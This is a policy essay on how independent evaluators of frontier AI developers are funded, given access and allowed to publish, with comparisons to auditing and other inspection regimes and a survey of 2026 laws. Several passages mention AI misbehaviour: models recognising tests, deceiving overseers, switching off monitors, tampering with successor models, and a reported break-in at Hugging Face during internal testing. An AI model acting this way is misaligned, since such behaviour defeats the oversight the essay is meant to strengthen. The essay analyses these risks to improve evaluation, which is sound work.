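Free model credits raise the same problem as a fee, since the developer can stop supplying them, but they are easier to deal with. A pooled fund could buy them at the normal price, or a law could require developers to supply them to whichever evaluator the administrator chose. The credits would then be a standard part of every evaluation rather than a favour to one evaluator.

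### When a competitor owns part of the evaluator

In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of four embedded assessors. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, is among Goodfire's investors. Goodfire might therefore be too harsh on OpenAI, whereas the usual worry is that an evaluator will be too kind to the company it assesses.

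Research on credit ratings gives some reason to think that owners can influence an evaluator's judgments. After Moody's became a public company in 2000, two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated companies in which these shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment. The study compares only two agencies, and it examines whether an agency favours its owners' investments, not whether it is harsher on its owners' competitors. A small investor in Goodfire would also have much less influence than shareholders who owned nearly a quarter of Moody's.

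OpenAI selected Goodfire, so it apparently doesn't expect unfair treatment. But a customer comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's would want to know that Anthropic had invested in the company assessing OpenAI. Goodfire could also learn confidential details about OpenAI that would be valuable to Anthropic. Goodfire should publish the size of Anthropic's stake and whether it gives Anthropic votes or a right to information. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks for embedded evaluators to be free of developer ownership, a condition Goodfire would fail if a stake of any size counts as ownership.

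Goodfire could still do useful work on OpenAI's models if an unconnected evaluator repeated the most important tests. Goodfire would be a poor choice to assess Anthropic or to compare the two companies, because Goodfire's investor would benefit from a report that favoured Anthropic.

### Selling the developer other services

An evaluator may also sell the developer other services. Tech Policy Press gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) examined payments to rating agencies in India and found that agencies gave higher ratings to companies that also bought other services from them. Those companies defaulted more often, and both effects grew with the amount paid.

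The higher default rate makes an innocent explanation less likely. If the agencies had given higher ratings because they had learned from their extra work that these companies were safe, the companies should have defaulted less often.

Accenture's partnership with Anthropic raises the same concern. In the model, F should include any other income that an adverse report would put at risk. If a consulting firm earned $1 million a year from evaluating a developer and $20 million from helping customers use its models, an honest adverse report could cost the firm about $40 million instead of $1.9 million. The figure would be lower if the firm's consulting clients chose it for other reasons. But losing even a small share of the consulting income could outweigh losing the evaluation fee.

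A pooled fund would not solve this problem by itself, because the administrator would control only the evaluation fee. The administrator would also need to ask evaluators what other business they do with the developer and exclude those that earn more than a set amount from it. India's 2025 audit rules are stricter. They bar auditors from checking their own work and exclude any auditor that is a business partner of the company it audits or has a contract with it outside the audit. A similar rule in AI would probably stop Accenture from assessing Anthropic.

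A strict ban would exclude many large consulting firms, which have the staff and security that small evaluators often lack. The administrator could still use these firms for tasks that require little judgement, such as confirming that a developer kept the logs it promised to keep.

### Is philanthropy better than fees?

Defenders of philanthropic funding can reply that a grant is still better than any of these arrangements. A foundation doesn't sell the model being tested, and it can fund an evaluator for several years without asking for a particular report. An evaluator with such a grant can turn down a developer's contract if the terms are bad, and can study a problem that no developer would pay anyone to look for. The donors' opinions about AI don't give the developer any power over the evaluator.

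This is largely right for a long grant from a foundation with no stake in a developer. In the model, the developer's opinion of a report would not affect the evaluator's income. The foundation's opinion might, but probably less directly than a paying developer's would, since a foundation funds a general programme of work and may not have a preferred result for each test.

The reply is weaker when a few donors fund the whole field, as the 2026 study of system cards found. An evaluator may find another client if a developer drops it, but it may have to close if it loses its main foundation. Donors who support AI safety because they fear a catastrophe may also prefer evaluators who share that fear. Their grants can affect what evaluators study even if they don't reward false alarms. For example, a grant programme for biological weapons tests will produce few reports on whether a model gives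 bad medical advice.

A government that requires every frontier developer to undergo regular evaluations also can't assume that donors will keep paying for them. Compulsory fees are more dependable, and it seems fair for the companies that profit from the models to pay them.

Foundations could do more good by paying for work that the compulsory fund is unlikely to support, including checks of the fund's own evaluations. Each year, evaluators whom the fund's administrator had never hired could repeat a random sample of tests and publish any differences in the results. They would need access to the same models, so the law creating the fund would have to require developers to grant it.

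## Access, publication and dismissal: the terms of the contract

An evaluator with no income from a developer still needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. The contract granting that permission usually lets the developer decide what the evaluator sees, what it may publish and whether it can come back. A developer can use these powers to change what the public learns, even if everything the evaluator publishes is true.

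### Five terms that can bend a finding

The scope of an evaluation is the set of models, records, staff and working time that the evaluator gets. A narrow scope can produce a reassuring result without any dishonesty. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than it had for the earlier o1. METR expected that more effort could get better performance from a model, so even accurately reported scores may have understated what the models could do.

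A redaction right lets the developer remove material from a report before publication. A developer could use it to delete bad news, but deleting some of the evidence may be enough to weaken the report's conclusion. Suppose an evaluator has ten reasons to think a safeguard is weak and may publish only the three least convincing. Its full conclusion would seem exaggerated, so it may soften the conclusion to fit those three reasons. Careful researchers are probably the most likely to do this.

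A publication delay lets the developer hold back a report temporarily. Some delay is reasonable because the developer needs time to fix security holes before attackers read about them. But developers replace their models every few months, so a report published three months late may come out after people have decided whether to use the model.

A veto lets the developer block a report. Suppose evaluators examine ten models and find serious problems in three. If developers veto two of those three reports, the public sees eight honest reports, and one of them (12.5%) describes serious problems, even though evaluators found such problems in 30% of the models.

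OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which gave it a veto over publication by requiring an outside tester to get written approval before publishing anything. The contracts also treated their own terms and the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI explained that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it listed several reports it had approved, but that list doesn't show whether it ever refused one.

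A termination right lets a party end the agreement before the evaluator has finished. Declining to renew the agreement has much the same effect. The developer may never need to do either to influence the evaluator, because an evaluator can fear losing access as well as repeat fees.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. The team received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

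Anthropic says that some information about safety would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, so it shows this information to evaluators and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

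| Agreement | Access | Length | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and METR | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Promised as ongoing | No veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence |
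| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Not public | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |
| OpenAI and METR | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | Not public | OpenAI may redact and request a delay |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Six weeks | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

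Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the OpenAI agreements. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This is a good remedy for a narrow scope, because readers can see what the evaluator was unable to examine.

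The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and outsiders have no other way to examine these models. If Transluce finds that the model deceives its overseers, it can tell OpenAI's board but not the public.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a different restriction on Apollo, which can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo can't get the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be wrong about work outside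 their own team, but it gives the company the most control over facts that nobody wrote down.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. This improves on the 2025 contracts, whose own terms were confidential. According to the announcement, Apollo has already worked with OpenAI to stress-test its alignment techniques. Apollo therefore knows the subject well, but it may be slow to notice a weakness that its earlier work missed.

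### Comparing the agreements with the Forum's five conditions

The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September set five minimum conditions for embedding. They cover independence, a variety of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation and access.

The letter asks that evaluators, to be independent, keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the developer. Transluce has editorial control except for the two publication limits. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic probably breaks the rule on other business. Goodfire's independence would be doubtful even without Anthropic's investment in it. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

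The letter also calls on developers to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Anthropic and OpenAI both use several evaluators, but OpenAI has given each one a mostly separate subject, so its evaluators will seldom have a chance to disagree on the same question.

The letter would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything Transluce learns inside the company. The letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that survives an unflattering report. Transluce lists neither among its terms, although OpenAI has no fee to withdraw because Transluce refuses payment.

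Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly on access. Under the letter's proposed condition, evaluators would get the same systems and data as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and could have candid one-on-one conversations with staff. METR's access at Anthropic seems close to this. Transluce writes that its access at OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Mowshowitz is glad that the agreements exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, and he considers the four partners good choices. He concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge but may well satisfy the weaker commitments in the White House Accord. OpenAI cited the accord but not the pledge, which he takes as a sign that the company is backing away from the pledge.

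Others object to the limits on talking to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. This rule would probably deter an engineer with a complaint about her managers from contacting Apollo.

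OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Starting small is sensible when neither side has done this before, but it also means that Transluce will write its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give it for the second.

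### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

In its November 5 assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic showed METR internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

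Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

From the public evidence alone, a reader could believe that research had barely sped up or that it had nearly tripled in speed. A score that combines many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about how difficult the tasks were gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR was more confident partly because of evidence that readers can't see.

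Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. According to METR, the company did not want confidential details to help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. A method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to competitors, and publishing it could intensify the race that Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow. But the same redactions protect the company's commercial lead. An outsider can't tell which reason Anthropic had for a given deletion, and it may have had both.

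METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It could also state its main conclusions about risk freely. It put a summary of the redactions at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret, and METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

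That warning means more because METR doesn't attach it to every report. In a similar summary in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the exceptions noted in the text. When an evaluator uses the same form of summary each time, readers can see when its evidence has become harder to check.

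The November assessment offers some evidence that METR is independent in fact. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic let METR publish this correction even though it was mildly embarrassing for the company.

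The main finding, that progress is fast, is a weaker test of METR's freedom because Anthropic had little reason to suppress it. Anthropic itself warns about fast progress, and its investors may like to hear about it. Its chief executive had already named AI building the next generation of AI as his first concern, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A report that Anthropic should not release a profitable model would test METR's freedom much more severely.

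The episode also cannot show whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence fairly. If the team had privately favoured a factor of 3 but written 2 to avoid a quarrel, the published report could look the same. One evaluator's talks with Anthropic about a job make this doubt harder to dismiss. But METR volunteered that its team was not unanimous, which would be unusual in a report written to please.

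Most of the work took place before Anthropic announced the embedded team, so different redaction rules may have applied. Anthropic calls its current redaction right narrow, whereas a right to remove "any non-public information" is about as broad as a redaction right can be. The embedded team's next report will be better evidence of how narrow the current right is.

A second reader could resolve some of the doubt without publishing any secrets. Anthropic could show the full report to a government institute such as AISI, or to an evaluator with different ties, which would then publish a short statement on whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusion. Anthropic could also sort the deletions into security risks, commercial secrets and everything else, so that readers would know how much was withheld for safety and how much for commercial reasons.

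### Bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Charnock and colleagues also cite nuclear power and meat production as industries where American law provides for on-site inspection.

Transluce's legal powers are very different from those of a bank examiner or a nuclear inspector. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can refuse its requests. An American bank examiner may look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A nuclear plant must give a resident inspector the same immediate access as its regular employees, and its staff may not warn one another that the inspector has arrived. The bank and the plant don't choose these officials and can't remove them for writing a harsh report.

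Banks and nuclear plants also pay much of the cost of their own supervision through compulsory fees, so who pays matters less to the comparison than one might expect.

Bank examiners also depend less on publication than METR does. Most of what they find stays confidential, but the regulator can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR has no such power over Anthropic. Its influence comes mainly from what it can tell the public and the company's leaders, so redactions weaken it more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner.

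Gyges considers the comparison with banks so misleading that it could undermine real regulation. His point that Anthropic can remove METR at will is much stronger than his complaint that METR has only about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. A nuclear plant with hundreds of workers may have only two or three resident inspectors, who can cover it because they choose what to look at and can call in specialists. Six people at Anthropic could also accomplish a lot if they had the same freedom and could not be dismissed at will.

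It is hard to establish whether inspectors become lenient after a long stay at one site. An inspector who reports fewer faults in her fifth year may have made friends with the staff, or the plant may have fixed its problems because of her earlier reports. Regulators also don't usually assign inspectors at random, so experienced ones may go to the most difficult sites. The American nuclear regulator has traditionally limited its resident inspectors to seven years at a site. The limit shows that the regulator takes the risk seriously, but not that moving inspectors makes them stricter.

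The closest evidence comes from auditing. The Chinese study of audit partners suggests that rotation helps when the new partner will check the previous partner's work. In Gujarat, a three-year limit on how long an auditor could serve a plant did not stop false reports, but the plants chose the next auditor. Replacing the METR staff who assess Anthropic might similarly weaken friendships without reducing METR's fear of losing access.

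### Does an evaluator need to work inside the company?

Apollo argues that outsiders without deep access will miss some of the worst risks. Evaluators have often received only a model's final version, shortly before release. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for months, and a model that works against its developer could already have tampered with its successor. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers everything it does. Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

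Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI's models carried out during internal testing. No test of a finished model could have caught that in time. The example makes a convincing case for earlier testing, but it doesn't show that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack. Apollo also stood to gain from demand for embedded evaluators, and signed its own agreement with OpenAI seven weeks later.

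The opposing argument is that working inside the company exposes evaluators to cultural capture. Gyges adds that a weak embedded evaluator may be worse than none, because the developer can point to it when someone proposes real regulation. Apollo Research partly agrees, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

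Evaluators can also examine more than the finished model without embedding in the company. In May 2026, before its team embedded at Anthropic, METR (2026) published a review of the company's February report on the risk that its models could automate research. Working from the report and additional private documents, METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The November assessment likewise relied on records and interviews. Access to private documents and candid staff may therefore provide much of the benefit of embedding, at least for questions about how a company works.

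Some questions seem to require an evaluator on site. To find out whether a monitoring system catches a misbehaving agent, someone has to try to get past the system while it is running. An evaluator working only from documents also has to know what to ask for, but one who sits with the engineers may hear about a problem nobody thought to write down.

An evaluation organisation could reduce the harm from working closely with a company by dividing the work. Some of its staff would run the tests and gather the records inside the company, and colleagues who had never worked there would decide how to interpret the results. The second group would need to see the confidential evidence, so the contract would have to let them read it in a secure room. They would still worry about their organisation's future access, but not about disappointing friends at the company. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at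 Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. If the first group saved its tests in a form others could rerun, a later team could check them.

### What happens after an unwelcome report

METR's May review is also the best available example of an evaluator keeping its access after criticising a developer. METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave its other evaluators.

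This counts against the claim that developers always punish criticism. But METR also agreed with the conclusion that the risk from the model was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the report. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning without asking it to give anything up. Anthropic may have decided that a critic of its reasoning would be a more credible evaluator, but a developer less interested in looking careful might decide otherwise.

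A contract could make retaliation harder by setting a minimum term and letting the developer end it early only for listed reasons, such as a serious security breach. The developer would have to give its reason in writing, and the evaluator could publish that reason and finish its report on what it had already seen. The developer could still decline to renew, but a public record of the refusal would at least let customers and officials question one that came soon after a critical report.

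The Forum's letter also asks for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits. A developer could accuse an evaluator of revealing a trade secret, and an organisation of 35 people might not be able to afford to defend itself, even if it would win. One solution is to give the developer a fixed period to mark confidential passages in the report, after which it can't sue over anything it left unmarked. The evaluator would still be liable for leaks outside the report.

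An evaluator's funding can survive a bad report only if the funder commits the money before anyone knows the findings. A foundation could promise to pay an embedded team's salaries for two years, even if the developer ended the agreement after six months. The team could then spend the remaining time writing up its work or testing another company's models. Without guaranteed funding, an evaluator might have to lay off the people who wrote the report, which would make their colleagues more cautious about criticizing developers.

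A direct line to the board is useful when the managers under criticism also control the evaluator's access. The letter asks for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and similar bodies. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives or directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted report, so it can check whether OpenAI hid something important, though it is still part of the organisation whose secrets it is reviewing.

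Directors may also hesitate to delay a product that competitors are about to match. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body when a company's own procedures have failed. The contract would need to exempt such reports from its confidentiality terms and set a deadline for the board's answer, perhaps two weeks. If Transluce found that an internal-only model was switching off its monitors, and the committee did nothing, Transluce could report this to officials but not to the public.

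## Licensing and inspecting the evaluators

A contract protects an evaluator only where the developer has agreed to its terms, and an evaluator can drop a self-imposed safeguard whenever it chooses. METR, for example, could start accepting money from AI companies, and nobody would have the authority to stop it. A safeguard is enforceable when someone outside the organisation can check whether it is followed and impose a penalty if it isn't. AEF-1 is self-imposed, because evaluators adopt it voluntarily and fill in their own checklists.

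Developers' promises to use outside evaluators are mostly self-imposed too. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment". A law can make such a promise partly enforceable. For example, Illinois will be able to fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

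### What an outside body can do

| Power | What the body does | Failure it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accreditation | Checks an evaluator's skills and procedures against a published standard | Customers can't tell a competent evaluator from an incompetent one |
| Licensing | Makes its approval a legal condition of doing the work | A developer hires an unqualified or dependent evaluator anyway |
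| Inspection | Examines work the evaluator has already done | A qualified evaluator does careless or biased work |
| Withdrawal of a licence | Stops the evaluator from working | An evaluator ignores the inspectors because nothing happens if it does |

Licensing evaluators does little good if nobody checks their work. Environmental auditors in Gujarat had to be certified, but false reports were common until an experiment introduced back-checks and changed who hired and paid the auditors.

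Inspection also needs a penalty behind it. In the fee model, a ban on all further work was a strong deterrent for an evaluator with several clients. A body that controls entry to the whole market can impose that ban, which no single client can do.

An inspector reads the evaluator's records and checks whether they support its conclusion, usually without repeating the test as a back-check would. Inspection is cheaper and can cover judgements that nobody can easily repeat, but an inspector is easier to fool than someone who repeats the test.

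### Do inspections improve financial audits?

American accounting firms used to review one another's work. For auditors of public companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced these reviews with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence to support their opinions.

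The most useful test involves foreign firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges. These firms must register with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, long refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that did not. The two groups had done work of similar quality before the inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and allowed less manipulation of earnings.

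Both groups had to register, so registration can't explain the difference. The study is therefore good evidence that inspection has an effect beyond that of licensing. But it wasn't a randomised experiment, and countries that admitted the inspectors may have been tightening their own rules at the same time.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) examines how audit firms responded after inspectors found more faults in their work. The firms issued more adverse opinions on the financial controls of clients whose accounts turned out to be wrong, which suggests that they got better at finding real problems and did not just become harsher on everyone.

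Investors also seem to trust inspected audits more. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the gradual start of the inspections to compare companies whose auditors were already under the new system with companies whose auditors were not. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits once a company's auditor had come under the system. This is evidence about independence in appearance, while the other two studies come closer to showing that the audit work itself improved.

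### When inspection rewards paperwork

The PCAOB's own figures are less encouraging. Its inspectors found that auditors had signed an opinion without enough evidence in 34% of the audits they reviewed in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many risky audits and may have become stricter, so these figures don't show that auditing got worse. But about twenty years of inspections have not made the problem rare.

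Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter (2019) interviewed audit partners for *PCAOB Inspections: Public Accounting Firms on "Trial"*. The partners gave the inspections some credit for better audits but complained about how much effort went into documentation to satisfy inspectors. Partners have an obvious reason to dislike inspections, but the complaint is plausible because an inspector who wasn't at the audit can judge only what the auditors wrote down.

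The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. To improve its inspection results, KPMG personnel reviewed some of those audits again and altered the files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay $50 million to settle the SEC's case over this and over cheating on training exams.

Inspection reports may not help customers much either. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies did not appear to use the PCAOB's reports when choosing an auditor, and concluded that less was known about differences between firms than under the old reviews. The PCAOB does not give firms an overall grade, and it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm addresses them within a year.

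An inspector who mainly read an AI evaluator's files would miss the most likely fault, which is weak testing. An evaluator could keep perfect records of ten half-hearted attempts to get a model to do something dangerous. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, which sometimes hide test samples among an analyst's ordinary cases. An AI licensing body could secretly train a model to have a dangerous ability, give it to evaluators, and see which of them found the ability. It could also rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests. Both checks would measure how well the evaluator finds dangerous abilities rather than how well it keeps records.

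### Breast implants and Europe's medical device certifiers

In the European Union, a company can't sell a riskier medical device until a certifier called a notified body approves it. Most notified bodies are private. National governments designate them, but the manufacturer chooses and pays the one that assesses its device, and a certificate from any of them is valid across the EU. Several proposed AI laws would create a similar system.

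Hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The company filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits. French government inspectors found it in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

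The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent, but the company maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

Nothing in the case shows that TÜV Rheinland went easy on PIP to keep its fee. TÜV Rheinland held the right licence and apparently followed the usual procedure, but it could not detect a manufacturer's lies that way. An AI evaluator would have the same problem if it tested only the model version and read only the logs that the developer supplied.

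The European Commission responded in 2013 by recommending surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every three years, and teams of experts from several countries began to assess the notified bodies themselves. The number of notified bodies fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60 over the next few years. A new regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made surprise visits compulsory at least once every five years and required notified bodies to test samples. It also bars a manufacturer from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires it to declare any earlier refusal.

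The last rule deals with a real problem. *How a Fake Hip Showed Up Failings in European Device Regulation* (Cohen, 2012) describes how reporters posed as the makers of a hip implant with the same faults as a recalled one and found a certifier prepared to approve it. An AI law could easily copy the rule by requiring a developer to tell each new evaluator which others it had approached in the past two years and why the work had ended.

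It is hard to say whether the stricter system has made devices safer, because so much changed at once, but it has created a backlog. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. In 2023 the EU extended its deadlines to as late as the end of 2028 so that hospitals would not run out of devices. There are far fewer AI products to assess, but also far fewer assessors, and a two-year wait would be too long for a model that its developer will replace in six months.

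### The law in December 2026

Illinois has the only American AI law that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Most of the other measures either set up a system that developers don't have to use or rely on companies' promises.

| Measure | Test of independence | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who can remove a bad one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and pay doesn't depend on results | Developer | Developer | Nobody |
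| California SB 813 | No operational or management dependence, freedom from the assessed company's control, and no financial ties that affect judgement | Developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer, at market rates | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | No interest likely to impair independence, plus rules on jobs and self-review | Company being audited | Company being audited | Government Operations Agency, or the Board of Accountancy for accountants |
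| Connecticut pilot | Presumably judged by the state when it approves a verifier | AI company, if it wants one | Presumably the AI company | Presumably the Department of Consumer Protection |
| EU Code of Practice | Freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence | Developer | Usually the developer | Nobody directly, though the AI Office can discount its work |
| White House Accord | None in law | Developer | Presumably the developer | Nobody |

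Under all of these measures, the company being assessed still chooses its evaluator. None of them uses pooled funds or outside assignment, which would remove the evaluator's fear of losing the next contract.

#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028, each developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and reporting. The auditor must have shown competence and have employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety.

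The ban on financial interests would stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire, in which it has invested, but would not stop OpenAI from doing so. It is less clear whether the ban covers Accenture's business partnership with Anthropic, because the Act does not define "financial interest". The Act also does not prohibit an auditor's staff from discussing jobs with the developer or having recently worked there. For most personal ties, it relies on disclosure, requiring the auditor to list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report and explain how it manages them.

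The developer must show auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it can make them read documents on its premises and limit their notes. But the developer writes the safety framework that they check it against, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

Illinois has little power over the auditor. Its fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, apply to the developer. If the auditor owned shares in the developer, the attorney general could presumably argue that no independent audit had taken place. But the state could not bar an independent auditor from future audits for doing poor work.

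Officials may also struggle to notice poor work. The developer sends them a redacted report, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. But the Act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" officials from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some of them.

#### California

California's governor signed two laws on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations, or IVOs (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO will report yearly on any funding changes that affect its independence.

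Nobody has to use an IVO, but an earlier draft of the law gave developers a strong reason to, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model harmed someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Dropping the presumption made verification less attractive, but it also reduced what a developer could gain by finding a lenient verifier.

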